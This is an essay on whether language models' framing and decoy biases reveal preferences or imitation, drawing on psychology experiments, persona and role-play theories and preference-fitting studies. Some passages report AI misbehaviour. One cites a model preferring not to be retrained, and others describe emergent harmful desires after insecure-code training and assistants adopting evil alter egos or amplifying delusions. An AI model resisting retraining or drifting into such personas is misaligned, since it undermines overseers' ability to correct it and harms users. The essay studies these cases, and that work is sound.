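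A reader may hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". People often use numbers this way. For example, someone with $50 can truthfully say they have $20 for a taxi. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, calls this the lower-bounding hypothesis and reviews the psychologist David Mandel's experiments on it. If a reader takes the numbers as minimums and treats every outcome above the minimum as equally likely, the programs no longer have equal expected outcomes.

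| How the reader takes the sure option | Expected survivors, "200 will be saved" | Expected survivors, "400 will die" | Expected survivors under the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly that number | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| At least that number | 400 | 100 | 200 |

Someone who reads the numbers as minimums and wants the most survivors should take the sure program under the first wording and the gamble under the second. This reversal doesn't require a reference point, a curved value function or a change of mind. Because the options otherwise tie, even a slight suspicion that the number might be higher is enough to cause it. A system that only computed expected values would also switch if it read the numbers this way, so a model's reversal is weaker evidence of human-like valuation than it first appears.

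Mandel tested the idea in three experiments, published in 2014. In the first, every participant answered both versions of the disease problem. One group read sure options worded "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", and the other read "at least 200" and "at least 400". The framing effect disappeared with "exactly" and was large with "at least".

The second experiment gave each participant only one version of a problem in which 600 people were stranded in a war-torn region, and added a condition with neither phrase. The effect was again not statistically significant with "exactly" and large with "at least". With neither phrase, it was medium-sized.

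In the third, the effect also disappeared for participants who read a full description of the sure option, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Mandel also asked participants how they had understood the number. When the description was incomplete, 64% said "at least" and 30% said "exactly", and only the "at least" group showed a framing effect.

If 64% of readers always chose the option that is better on the "at least" reading and the rest split evenly, 82% would choose the sure program under the lives-saved wording and 18% under the deaths wording. That 64-point gap is larger than the students' 50-point gap, so this reading is common enough to account for the whole effect in principle.

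### Does the effect survive the word "exactly"?

Other psychologists have found the framing effect even with the word "exactly" in the problem. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, repeated Mandel's second experiment with about 98 people in each condition instead of about 38, and found a strong effect (p < .001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs the problem with "exactly" in his classes every year, and the effect has appeared each time. The table compares Mandel's percentages with those from Simonsohn's two most recent years at the time, which included 250 students in total.

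| Who answered | Added word | Sure option, "saved" | Sure option, "die" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel's participants | none | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel's participants | "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Simonsohn's students | "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 points |

With about 38 people per condition, Mandel's gap of 16 points has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so his data are compatible with no effect and with one as large as Simonsohn's. As Simmons and Nelson note, the reduction from 32 points to 16 was not itself significant (p = .293). Finding a significant effect when a word is left out and no significant effect when it is included doesn't show that the word made the difference.

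In his reply, which Fisher summarises, Mandel uses the same point to support the opposite conclusion, since his results and the replication's don't differ significantly. He also noted that the replication's participants seemed largely insensitive to the difference between "exactly" and "at least", which is puzzling if they were reading closely. But in 2016 Chick, Reyna and Corbin found a framing effect using Mandel's "exactly" wording and extra instructions meant to ensure that participants read the numbers as exact. Inattention is a less likely explanation for that result.

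The newest test omits the word and uses complete descriptions instead. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) had 1,697 American adults each make four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The descriptions mentioned the good side of each option, the bad side or both, in every combination. Framing effects persisted when the descriptions were complete. Most earlier studies had found that complete descriptions remove the effect, but this sample was much larger than that of the previous study to find that it persists, which had 97 participants.

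The pattern across the combinations suggests that readers respond to the tone of a description as well as to its gaps. In a model that DeKay carries over from earlier work with Dou, a description scores +1 if it mentions only the good side of an option, −1 if it mentions only the bad side and 0 if it mentions both. The pull towards the gamble is the gamble's score minus the sure option's score, and

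predicted framing effect = (pull under loss wording − pull under gain wording) / 2

In the classic problem, the gamble scores 0 under both wordings, while the sure option scores +1 under gain wording and −1 under loss wording, which gives (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1. The table compares the model's predictions with what researchers have usually found.

| Sure option mentions | Gamble mentions | Predicted effect | Usual finding |
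|---|---|---|---|
| "200 saved" or "400 die" | both outcomes | 1 | the classic effect |
| both groups of people | both outcomes | 0 | no effect, though DeKay found one |
| "400 not saved" or "200 do not die" | both outcomes | −1 | reversed effect |
| "200 saved" or "400 die" | only the chance that all are saved, or that all die | 0 | no effect |
| "200 saved" or "400 die" | only the chance that none are saved, or that none die | 2 | larger effect |

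DeKay and Dou's 2024 data included a framing effect that neither this model nor its rivals predicted. Together, the studies suggest that an incomplete description can produce a framing effect, but that people also show the effect when the description is complete. The "at least" reading probably explains part of the human effect but not most of it.

The question is more open for language models, which might read numbers as minimums more or less often than people do. Bose's results count against this explanation for gpt-oss-120B, whose framing effect was large only when the prompt named the experiment. Naming the experiment doesn't change what "200" means, so the model would have to read it as "at least 200" mainly in those prompts for the explanation to hold.

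### Is the "at least" reading a mistake?

Fisher points out that the lower-bounding hypothesis alone doesn't make the reversal rational. If "200" in the disease problem means exactly 200, readers who take it to mean "at least 200" have misunderstood the problem, and their choices follow sensibly from that misunderstanding.

Linguists disagree about what number words mean. On one traditional view, "200" literally means "at least 200", and a listener narrows it to "exactly 200" from context, reasoning that a speaker who knew of more survivors would have mentioned them. Others think number words have both senses, with "exactly" the more basic. Still others think they have neither sense until context supplies one.

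Readers can take the story's phrase "exact scientific estimates" as a promise of exact numbers or as a reminder that the numbers are estimates. Context can also remove the framing effect. In 1996, Jou, Shanteau and Harris told participants that a scarce substance could cure the disease and that there was only enough for 200 people. The effect disappeared, and Mandel suggested that readers then took the first number to mean at most 200.

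Whether the reading is correct makes little difference to the imitation objection. A model that misreads "200" has made a comprehension error, which is neither a copy of people's usual answer nor evidence of how much the model values lives.

### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

Wording can also carry information that the numbers don't. According to Sher and McKenzie (2006), a listener may learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers don't choose between them at random. They call two frames information equivalent only when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. On their view, reacting to wording is irrational only when the frames are information equivalent.

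Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe an experiment with a die that had five sides of one colour and one of the other. Participants rolled it six times and described the outcome. When black came up three times, 83% of participants reported how many times black had come up if black was the rare colour, but only 36% did if it was the common colour. People tend to mention whatever there is more of than they expected. A listener who starts with even odds that black is the rare colour, and then hears that the die came up black three times in six, should raise that probability to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 0.70.

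Listeners draw information from how a speaker frames a description. People given one full glass and one empty glass were more likely to use the one that had started full when asked to set out "a half-empty cup" than when asked for "a half-full cup". Similarly, a doctor who quotes a treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate gives some evidence that the death rate is unusually high, so a patient who becomes warier is responding sensibly.

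The disease problem is harder to explain in this way, and Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether information leakage matters much there. In a preliminary experiment, participants read complete descriptions of both programs, said which they preferred, and then described the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it by the number saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who initially thought either preference equally likely should, after hearing "saved", put the probability that the speaker favours the sure program at 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48), or about 0.63. After hearing "die", the probability should be about 0.27.

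The committee would then have some reason to favor the options the students favored. However, when the speakers in this experiment described the gamble, they usually gave both the chance that everyone would be saved and the chance that everyone would die. The 1981 problem uses one kind of wording throughout, so the strength of the hint there is unknown.

If framing effects come from inferences that listeners draw from a speaker's wording, they should vanish when that wording is no longer trustworthy. Leong (2018) reports such a result in a conference poster. When speakers and listeners competed, speakers stopped choosing frames according to what was normal, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames. The study tested descriptions of a single quantity, not choices between gambles, but an automatic reaction to positive words would not have disappeared so completely.

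A language model could learn the same habit from ordinary text. A writer who describes a policy by the lives it saves is more likely to go on to recommend it, so a network trained to predict the next word does better if it uses that clue. A defender of the imitation objection can reply that the model is still copying, since it adopts the preference that the writer's wording implies. This is a fair description, but it also fits a person with firm goals who takes a hint from someone better informed. Following such hints therefore doesn't show whether the model has goals or where they come from.

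### Decoys as information about the market

A shopper can learn from the menu, much as a listener can learn from a speaker's wording. Suppose the shopper doesn't know what a quality rating of 50 means for a $1.80 beer. If the shelf holds only the target and the competitor, 50 is the lowest rating there. When the shop adds a $1.80 beer with a rating of 40, the shopper learns that beers at this price can be worse, and the target begins to look like good value. The competitor gets no similar benefit because there is no other $2.60 beer on the shelf.

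The menu is also evidence about other customers. Shops don't usually stock what nobody buys, so a cheap, mediocre beer suggests that many people care more about price than quality. A shopper who is unsure of their own taste, and expects to resemble other people, has some reason to choose the cheaper beer. A decoy near the competitor, such as a beer that costs $3.00 and rates 70, would suggest that people will pay a lot for quality, and so would favour the competitor. This inference would therefore produce the decoy effect in both directions as long as the shopper is uncertain, even if nobody values the target differently for its own sake.

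An assistant recommending a product faces this kind of uncertainty because it must guess what the user likes from very little information. If its recommendation changes when the user lists a third, worse phone, the assistant may be treating the list as a clue to the user's budget.

The inference account struggles to explain decoy effects when the menu adds little information about the options. One of Huber and colleagues' categories was lotteries, and someone who knows a lottery's odds and prize already knows almost everything that matters to the choice. The slime mould's preferences also shifted when a poorer food was added, and a slime mould doesn't draw inferences from which options are available. Some decoy effects must therefore have a simpler cause, perhaps comparisons of the kind that decision by sampling describes.

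### Comprehension and premise 5

The linguistic accounts weaken premise 5 by making its comparison, between a network that only predicts people and one with a preference like a person's, depend on the wording. Under the classic wording, both networks could easily switch between the programs. The first would switch because people do, and the second because it prefers more survivors and interprets the two descriptions as different outcomes. If the sure options say "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the second network no longer has a reason to switch, but the first should still switch because Simonsohn's students did. A reversal is then more likely from the first network, so a reversal that persists with the word "exactly" counts in favour of imitation.

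Even so, the opposite result would not be evidence of a preference. A model that stopped switching might prefer that fewer people die, but a calculator that found the two programs equal and always picked the first one listed would also stop switching. A model could understand that one description leaves room for more survivors without caring whether they survive.

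## If a preference was learned by imitation, is it still a preference?

People learn much of what they care about by copying others. A student might start drinking coffee because everyone in the library does, but if she still drinks it ten years later, we would still say she likes coffee. Defenders of preferences in models can reply to the imitation objection in the same way. Even if a model got its biases from human writing, that doesn't settle whether they are preferences, since people also get many of their tastes from others.

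In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, observe that children model their behaviour on real or fictional people. They predict that language models will do the same with characters in their training text. As evidence about models, they cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better or worse. They treat the claim about children as common knowledge, which is enough for the reply from origins.

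### Copying a taste and copying an answer

The reply shows that a copied bias can be a model's own. But the imitation objection is about evidence, and a model could copy the answer without having the preference. Nobody has this worry about the coffee drinker, because there is so much other evidence that she likes coffee. She makes it when she is alone, pays more for the kind she likes and gets annoyed when the machine breaks.

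A critic could compare the model to a waiter who never drinks but recommends the house red because he has noticed that most guests enjoy it. He learned his answer from other people, as a student might learn to drink coffee, but he learned only what they like. A guest who asks him one question can't tell him apart from a waiter who loves the wine. A person who copies a taste goes on to act on it and finds the results satisfying or frustrating, whereas a system that predicts people may only report their tastes.

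This answer to the reply depends on what "satisfying" means. It can mean getting what one wants, as when a grandmother wants her grandchildren to prosper and they do, even if she never hears about it. It can also mean having a certain feeling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, leave room for both senses, listing pleasures and pains separately from satisfied and frustrated desires among the things that make a life go well or badly. A critic who means the feeling assumes that a preference requires feeling, which many philosophers dispute. If the critic means getting what one wants, the point is more modest: we can't tell from one answer about an imaginary disease whether the model is trying to bring anything about.

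Some evidence suggests that networks learn more than answers from examples. Marks and colleagues review experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the model then expressed desires to harm people. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly harmful, although the code was essentially the same. Marks and colleagues compare this difference to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. If the network had learned only which code to write, both kinds of training should have had the same effect.

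Models can also learn a behavior from a description of it. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of German replies. Psychology textbooks similarly describe how people respond to framing, so a model might learn the framing effect by reading about it and then produce it whenever it plays a human participant. It would then be doing more than repeating a stored answer, but without any concern for the people with the disease.

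The comparison with acquired tastes has another weakness. The student learned to like coffee from people who liked it, but hardly anyone learns the framing effect that way, and the capuchins that switched between a sure thing and a gamble had nobody to copy. In people, the effect is a by-product of how they value outcomes or read the question. A network could copy this by-product without the process behind it. That seems to fit Bose's results for gpt-oss-120B, where the model showed a large framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. The reply from origins is more convincing for a goal such as saving lives, which a model could plausibly learn from people who have it.

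### The preferences that best explain behaviour

Whether a copied bias can count as a preference depends on what a preference requires beyond a standing tendency to rank outcomes. The three accounts below differ on this. Llama 4 Maverick is a good test case because its choices changed more with the wording than any other model's in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment.

Interpretationists, of whom the philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best known, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain and predict its behaviour. According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, interpretationists look for patterns in behaviour as a whole, and don't require a desire to match any particular inner state or its owner to be conscious. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied the approach to ChatGPT. Berger and Dung (2026),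 in *Mask or Mind?*, summarise their version as the view that the right description of a model's desires is the one that best combines predictive accuracy, precision and tractability (how easy it is to use).

We can describe a chooser in the framing experiments as preferring the sure option, or as preferring the sure option when the wording is about gains and the gamble when it is about losses. The table shows how often each description would have predicted the answers, assuming that half of the questions used each wording.

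| Who answered | "Prefers the sure option" | "Sure option for gains, gamble for losses" |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 47% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 63% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.5% | 63.5% |

For Llama 4 Maverick, the description that mentions the wording fits much better than the simpler one, and an interpretationist could say that the model has a preference with the human pattern. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the simpler description fits better, even though both models have a framing gap. If a person chose as these two models do, we would naturally say that they like to play safe and sometimes waver when they read about deaths.

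But the model might instead want to give the answer most people would give, and this description makes the same predictions as the one in the last column. Most of the 1981 students followed the same pattern, so no data from this experiment can favour either description. Precision and tractability don't decide between them either, because "answers as most people would" covers far more questions but yields a prediction only where someone knows what most people would say. To choose between them, an interpretationist would have to look at the rest of the model's behaviour.

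The imitation objection is therefore a valid warning that one reframed answer fits several sets of desires, but it does not show that imitation and preference exclude each other. The probability calculation for the objection assumed that a model either has a preference or only imitates. Interpretationists reject that assumption. If a network responded in every situation exactly as a particular person would, the best way to predict it would be to attribute that person's preferences to it. On their account, it would then have those preferences, however it came to behave that way.

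Many philosophers think this is too generous, and David Chalmers has proposed a way to postpone the dispute. In his terms, a system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that desire, whether or not it really has the desire. On this usage, Llama 4 Maverick could have a quasi-preference for gambling when a prompt describes losses, and the dispute would be over what more a preference requires.

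### The right kind of inner state

Representational accounts add a requirement about the system's internal states. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes this approach, on which a desire involves a state that carries information, has content that can be right or wrong or satisfied or unsatisfied, can cause things to happen, and plays a certain role in the system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask about both internal representations and dispositions to act.

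Suppose researchers could inspect Llama 4 Maverick's internal states as it reads that 400 people will die. They might find a state that represents the deaths as a loss from a starting point of nobody dead, and find that strengthening this state makes the model more likely to gamble. That state would have much of what a representational account requires of a preference. They might instead find that a state representing what most respondents choose determines the answer. This state would also have a content and an effect, but it would play the role of a belief, because it would lead to an answer only in combination with some tendency to match respondents. On a representational account, the model would then have a belief about people and perhaps a desire to agree with them, but no preference about the deaths.

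Since both models would give the same answer, the objection succeeds against anyone who infers a preference from the answer alone. It doesn't show that the preference is missing, because training a network to predict text could produce either state. The reply from origins is also right on this account as far as it goes. A state that values deaths as losses would count for the same reasons whether evolution or a library of human writing had put it there. (Some philosophers do think that a state's history helps to fix what it represents, and on their version the training would matter.)

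A network can hold relevant information that doesn't affect its answers. In Zhu and colleagues' study, Llama 3 70B's embeddings predicted people's choices far better than its own answers did. For other traits, researchers have found inner states that do affect behavior. Marks and colleagues describe work by Templeton and colleagues, who found patterns of activity that are strong when a network processes passages about people being sarcastic, secretive or flattering. When Templeton and colleagues injected one of these patterns into the network, the assistant behaved in the corresponding way. This is evidence that a network's model of a human trait can steer what it does, although sarcasm is a way of talking, not a ranking of outcomes.

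### Preferences that require feeling

On a third kind of account, wanting something involves feeling, so choices alone are never enough to show a preference. Cook, Modig and colleagues take this view in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a study published by the Federal Reserve, where they write that language models "don't actually want anything: they aren't sentient". They also say that training instils tendencies similar to preferences, so they disagree with interpretationists partly about which tendencies should be called preferences.

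If wanting requires sentience, Llama 4 Maverick's reversal is no evidence of a preference, and the imitation objection's conclusion is true whether or not the model learned the reversal by imitation. A framing effect in a network that had developed it without any human text would also be no evidence of a preference, and neither is the shift in a slime mould's choices when a poorer food appeared. Imitation becomes relevant later, when someone offers a model's description of its feelings as evidence that it has them. Berger and Dung quote a GPT model which, when researchers asked it to talk about something that made it anxious, described its heart racing and its palms sweating before a speech. It has no heart or palms, so the description must come from people who do.

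Preferences in general probably don't require feeling. A man still prefers one job to another while he is asleep, and he may feel nothing when he chooses the cheaper of two electricity tariffs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute mental states to language models when we can understand those states in undemanding terms, though further evidence could overturn such attributions. The paper includes knowledge, beliefs and desires among these states, and recommends more caution about consciousness. Feeling may still matter a great deal to whether anyone should care if a model gets what it prefers, which is a separate question from whether it has preferences.

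### Whose preference would it be?

So far "the model" has meant both the network and the assistant, but the character version of the objection attributes the bias only to the character whose words the network produces. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) defend this distinction in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They call the network, together with the procedure that draws words from it, a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. In their view, a simulacrum can appear to have preferences to the extent that the network plays the part convincingly, but the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions".

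Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is a game of twenty questions in which a person tries to guess an object that a chatbot has been asked to think of. The chatbot doesn't pick an object at the start, but it gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers, and if the player regenerates that reply, it sometimes names a different object that also fits. They think characters work the same way. The network keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation gradually narrows them down.

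They also suggest regenerating replies to find out whether a chatbot is making something up. If it is, the replies will vary widely, whereas a chatbot playing someone with a firm belief will keep giving much the same reply. The same test makes sense for preferences. Under gain wording, GPT-4o chose the safe option in every run, as a character with a firm preference would. Under loss wording it chose the safe option 59% of the time, so the chance that two separate runs would disagree was about

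2 × 0.59 × 0.41 ≈ 0.48

or somewhat less if the four scenarios drew different answers. Whatever produced the answers to the loss wording, it was not one character with a settled ranking of the sure option and the gamble. The students who read about deaths were divided too, but each of them may have had a settled ranking, because different people gave the different answers.

The role-play account might even explain the framing effect without inconsistent preferences. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could do this by playing a dishonest Alice, or by switching to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, so that no character lies. Similarly, in the disease problem, the network might play a cautious public-health official when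 the options are described in lives saved, and a desperate one who will try anything when they are described in deaths. Each official would have a consistent attitude to risk, but the network would not. This is only a possibility, but it shows why a reversal in the network's answers need not be a reversal in anyone's preferences.

### Is a stable character enough?

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about networks that had only been pretrained. They say it is unclear how post-training affects their account, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. Nearly all the chatbots in the framing experiments had been post-trained, which pushes a network towards playing one character almost all the time.

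Marks and colleagues think that the distinction still holds. On their account, a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They readily attribute preferences to the Assistant but are wary of attributing them to the network. They argue that these attributions are useful because they yield predictions. For example, someone who knows that Claude, as a character, prefers not to answer harmful requests can predict that it would also prefer not to be retrained to comply with them.

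This is close to an interpretationist case for saying that the Assistant has preferences, but the analogy that Marks and colleagues use counts against it. They compare the Assistant to people in a story that a network wrote, in which a man named David gives his ex-colleague Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. Describing David as ambitious makes sense and helps predict what he will do next, yet nobody has that ambition. So a description can be useful even if there is no preference for it to describe. The Assistant differs from David in that it deals with real people and increasingly acts through software. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a system can send email or spend money, the distinction between playing an agent and being one can look "a little moot".

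According to Berger and Dung, Chalmers holds that a network goes beyond playing a character and realises it, and so has the character's quasi-desires, if it never drops the part. Calling its behaviour role play would then not help anyone predict it. Human actors stop behaving like Hamlet after the performance, which shows that they never wanted his revenge. According to the summary of a talk on the subject, Chalmers also identifies who has the quasi-desires in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He thinks that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. A commenter on the Substack newsletter pauldfr similarly suggests that talk of role play comes from a misguided search for one set of desires for the whole model.

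Under this proposal, the imitation objection loses much of its force against a stable character. Even if the character's tastes came from human writing, they would still be its own, just as the student's taste for coffee would still be hers if it came from her friends. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter statement of Marks and colleagues' idea, human-like behaviour seems to be the default in AI assistants, without developers having to instil it. The Assistant's human biases could then be its own in the same way, even if it acquired them by imitation.

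Relying on stability raises three difficulties. The first, as Berger and Dung point out, is that nobody has said how much stability is enough. The threshold matters because real assistants do not always stay in character. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes normally helpful models that adopt evil alter egos or amplify users' delusions, and Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations can push a network away from its usual character.

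Systems with equally stable behaviour could also differ internally. Berger and Dung note that two systems might behave identically while one has a character's desires and the other represents them, as a biographer represents a politician's desires. They take identical behaviour as only some evidence that the systems are alike internally. Looking for the difference directly is also hard, because it isn't obvious how to tell a network's representation of its own belief from its representation of a character's.

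Finally, a stable character may still feel nothing. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversations and offers no account that includes experience. Someone who thinks preferences require feeling will have the same complaint, however consistent the character is.

Stability is the most pressing problem for decision biases. An assistant with a stable attitude to gains and losses should keep it regardless of what the prompt reveals about the experiment or how it describes the assistant's personality. In Bose's tests, gpt-oss-120B's framing effect depended on both.

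### A bias that appears in every role

A bias that survives every change of character may belong to the network, but it need not be a preference. Marks and colleagues discuss a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to make a mistake, or may believe the claim. If every character in the author's books believed it, the obvious explanation would be the author's ignorance, which would reveal nothing about what the author wants.

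Some biases in models look like quirks of comprehension. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They trace this to a strong tendency to say "no" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. They suspect that the network failed to combine the idea that the Assistant says "no" to such questions with the idea that it is knowledgeable. A network that read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" in every role would have a similar quirk. It would show a framing effect as a clerk, a gambler or a doctor, and the effect would not come from an attitude to risk.

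There is also a more ordinary explanation for a bias that appears in every role. Most roles that anyone would try are human, and most groups of people show the framing effect, so a network that predicted them all accurately would show the effect in all of them. If the imitation objection is right, we should therefore expect the bias in every human role. Only roles that ought to lack the bias could provide evidence against the objection, so the choice of characters matters in any probe across personas.

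In one result from Marks and colleagues, the Assistant's preferences seem to affect what the network writes for the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. In one version, heads meant working out the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, which Claude likes doing, and tails meant writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The text stopped just before the user reported how the coin had landed, and the network continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

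Marks and colleagues repeated a coin-toss test with five liked and five disliked tasks, pairing each liked task with each disliked one both ways round, for 50 texts in all. The coin was supposed to be fair, and the network was predicting the user's words, so the Assistant's manners and usual refusals weren't involved. The network strongly favoured the toss that led to the liked task, whether that was heads or tails. Before post-training, the same network gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Pretraining on human text hadn't produced the tilt, so predicting what people would write doesn't explain it.

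Marks and colleagues offer three readings. The network itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences. It may have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over into whatever the network writes, in which case the preferences are still only the character's. They don't think the result does much to show which reading is right.

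It would be a mistake to extend the coin test's result to gains and losses, because the test concerns which tasks a model likes, and post-training teaches a model a great deal about that. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiments, pretraining mostly shaped the pattern of decision biases, so one would expect the opposite result for those biases, with any tilt already present before the network learned to be an assistant. Such a tilt would be harder to attribute to the Assistant and easier to explain as a prediction of how people choose.

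## Do the choices guide what a model does outside the question?

A preference guides choice, so a model that has one should also act on it outside a survey. There is no particular reason to expect this of a system that only predicts people's answers. Most tests of whether a model does so first measure what it appears to prefer, using many choices between two options to place the options on a single scale.

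### From pairs of choices to a scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted such scales to 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive $5,000" and "You receive a ceramic coffee mug". They gave each model two outcomes at a time and required it to name the one it preferred. They repeated each pair 20 times, reversing the order in half of the runs.

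The method assumes that a chooser's valuation of an outcome varies a little from run to run. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ turns a distance on the scale into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 50%, and a distance of 1 gives about 84%.

For example, let the square root equal 1 for every pair. Suppose a model picks $5,000 over the mug in 17 of 20 runs (85%), and the mug over three hours of translating legal documents in 14 of 20 (70%). Since Φ(1.04) is about 0.85 and Φ(0.52) is about 0.70, we can put the mug at 0, the money at 1.04 and the translation at −0.52. The scale then predicts the choice between the money and the translation, which the model hasn't yet been given. The money is 1.56 above the translation, so the model should pick it in about 94% of runs, or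 roughly 19 of 20. If it usually picked the translation instead, its choices would form a cycle, and no positions on a line could reproduce them.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the scales on pairs they had left out of the fitting. GPT-4o's scale predicted 92.0% of those choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy rose with models' scores on a general knowledge test (correlation about 0.76), and circular choices became rarer, falling below 1% of triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems that go beyond "simply parroting training biases".

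Coherent choices are good evidence against random answering but weak evidence against imitation. Most people would also take the money over the mug and the mug over the legal documents, so a network that became better at predicting people would become more coherent. The same study found that larger models' scales resemble one another more closely, and proposes that this is because developers pretrain them on overlapping data. Larger models also came closer to discounting delayed rewards as people do, along a hyperbolic curve that is steep at first and then flattens. Either imitation or a shared decision structure would explain that.

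Mazeika and colleagues went beyond paired choices by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. Larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility, but this test still relied on asking models what they would do.

### What the scale can't detect

A scale can fit a model's choices well even when the framing effect is large, because the method gives each description its own position. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are different texts, so they would be separate entries. A scale could reproduce Llama 4 Maverick's 79-point gap, with no conflict among the four entries, by putting the sure option about 1.0 above the gamble under gain wording and about 1.6 below it under loss wording. If a researcher pooled the two wordings, the model would look almost indifferent between the sure option and the gamble.

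A decoy needs a menu of at least three options, and these experiments always offered two, so they couldn't detect decoy effects. The fitted scale also implies that decoy effects can't occur, because a chooser who draws a utility for each item and takes the highest always satisfies regularity, the condition that decoy effects violate. So if a model with a 92% fit also showed a decoy effect, the scale would be wrong about how the model chooses from longer menus.

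### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

In people, a preference usually affects effort as well as answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same holds for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They fitted a scale for each model in each of four domains. Three domains covered lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth covered political policies. The 28 scales predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average and 88.9% at worst.

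Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. Prompts came in pairs that differed only in the outcome, with one from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models, which did not see the outcomes, chose the better piece by majority vote. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 such comparisons, and ran several others to check that the test could detect a difference.

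| What the two prompts compared | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against one the model ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome, against the plain prompt from the effort test | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Urging the model to do its best, against no such urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
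| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The prospect of a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of a model's work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the model to do its best helped in 25 of them. A wider gap between the two outcomes on the model's preference scale did not help either. Models did no better work even with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing their essays did not change the result.

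This is quite strong evidence that the fitted rankings don't work as incentives in these models. A sentence of encouragement improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. That counts against the reply that post-training pushes assistants to work equally hard whichever charity benefits, as a conscientious translator would. However, the experiment didn't test people, so we don't know how much a preferred cause would improve a human translator's work under the same conditions.

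However, the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund a harmful cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals. So a stated outcome can change how well a model works. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose. This suggests that post-training produced an aversion that affects what models do, while the finer rankings measured by paired choices did not affect it.

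### Advice, refusals and test scores

Preferences carried over much better when the later behaviour was also a choice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models. They ranked 72 entities by each model's paired choices, and checked the result by asking the model to rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

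In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities should get a donation. The ranking implied by each model's advice correlated with that model's preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low.

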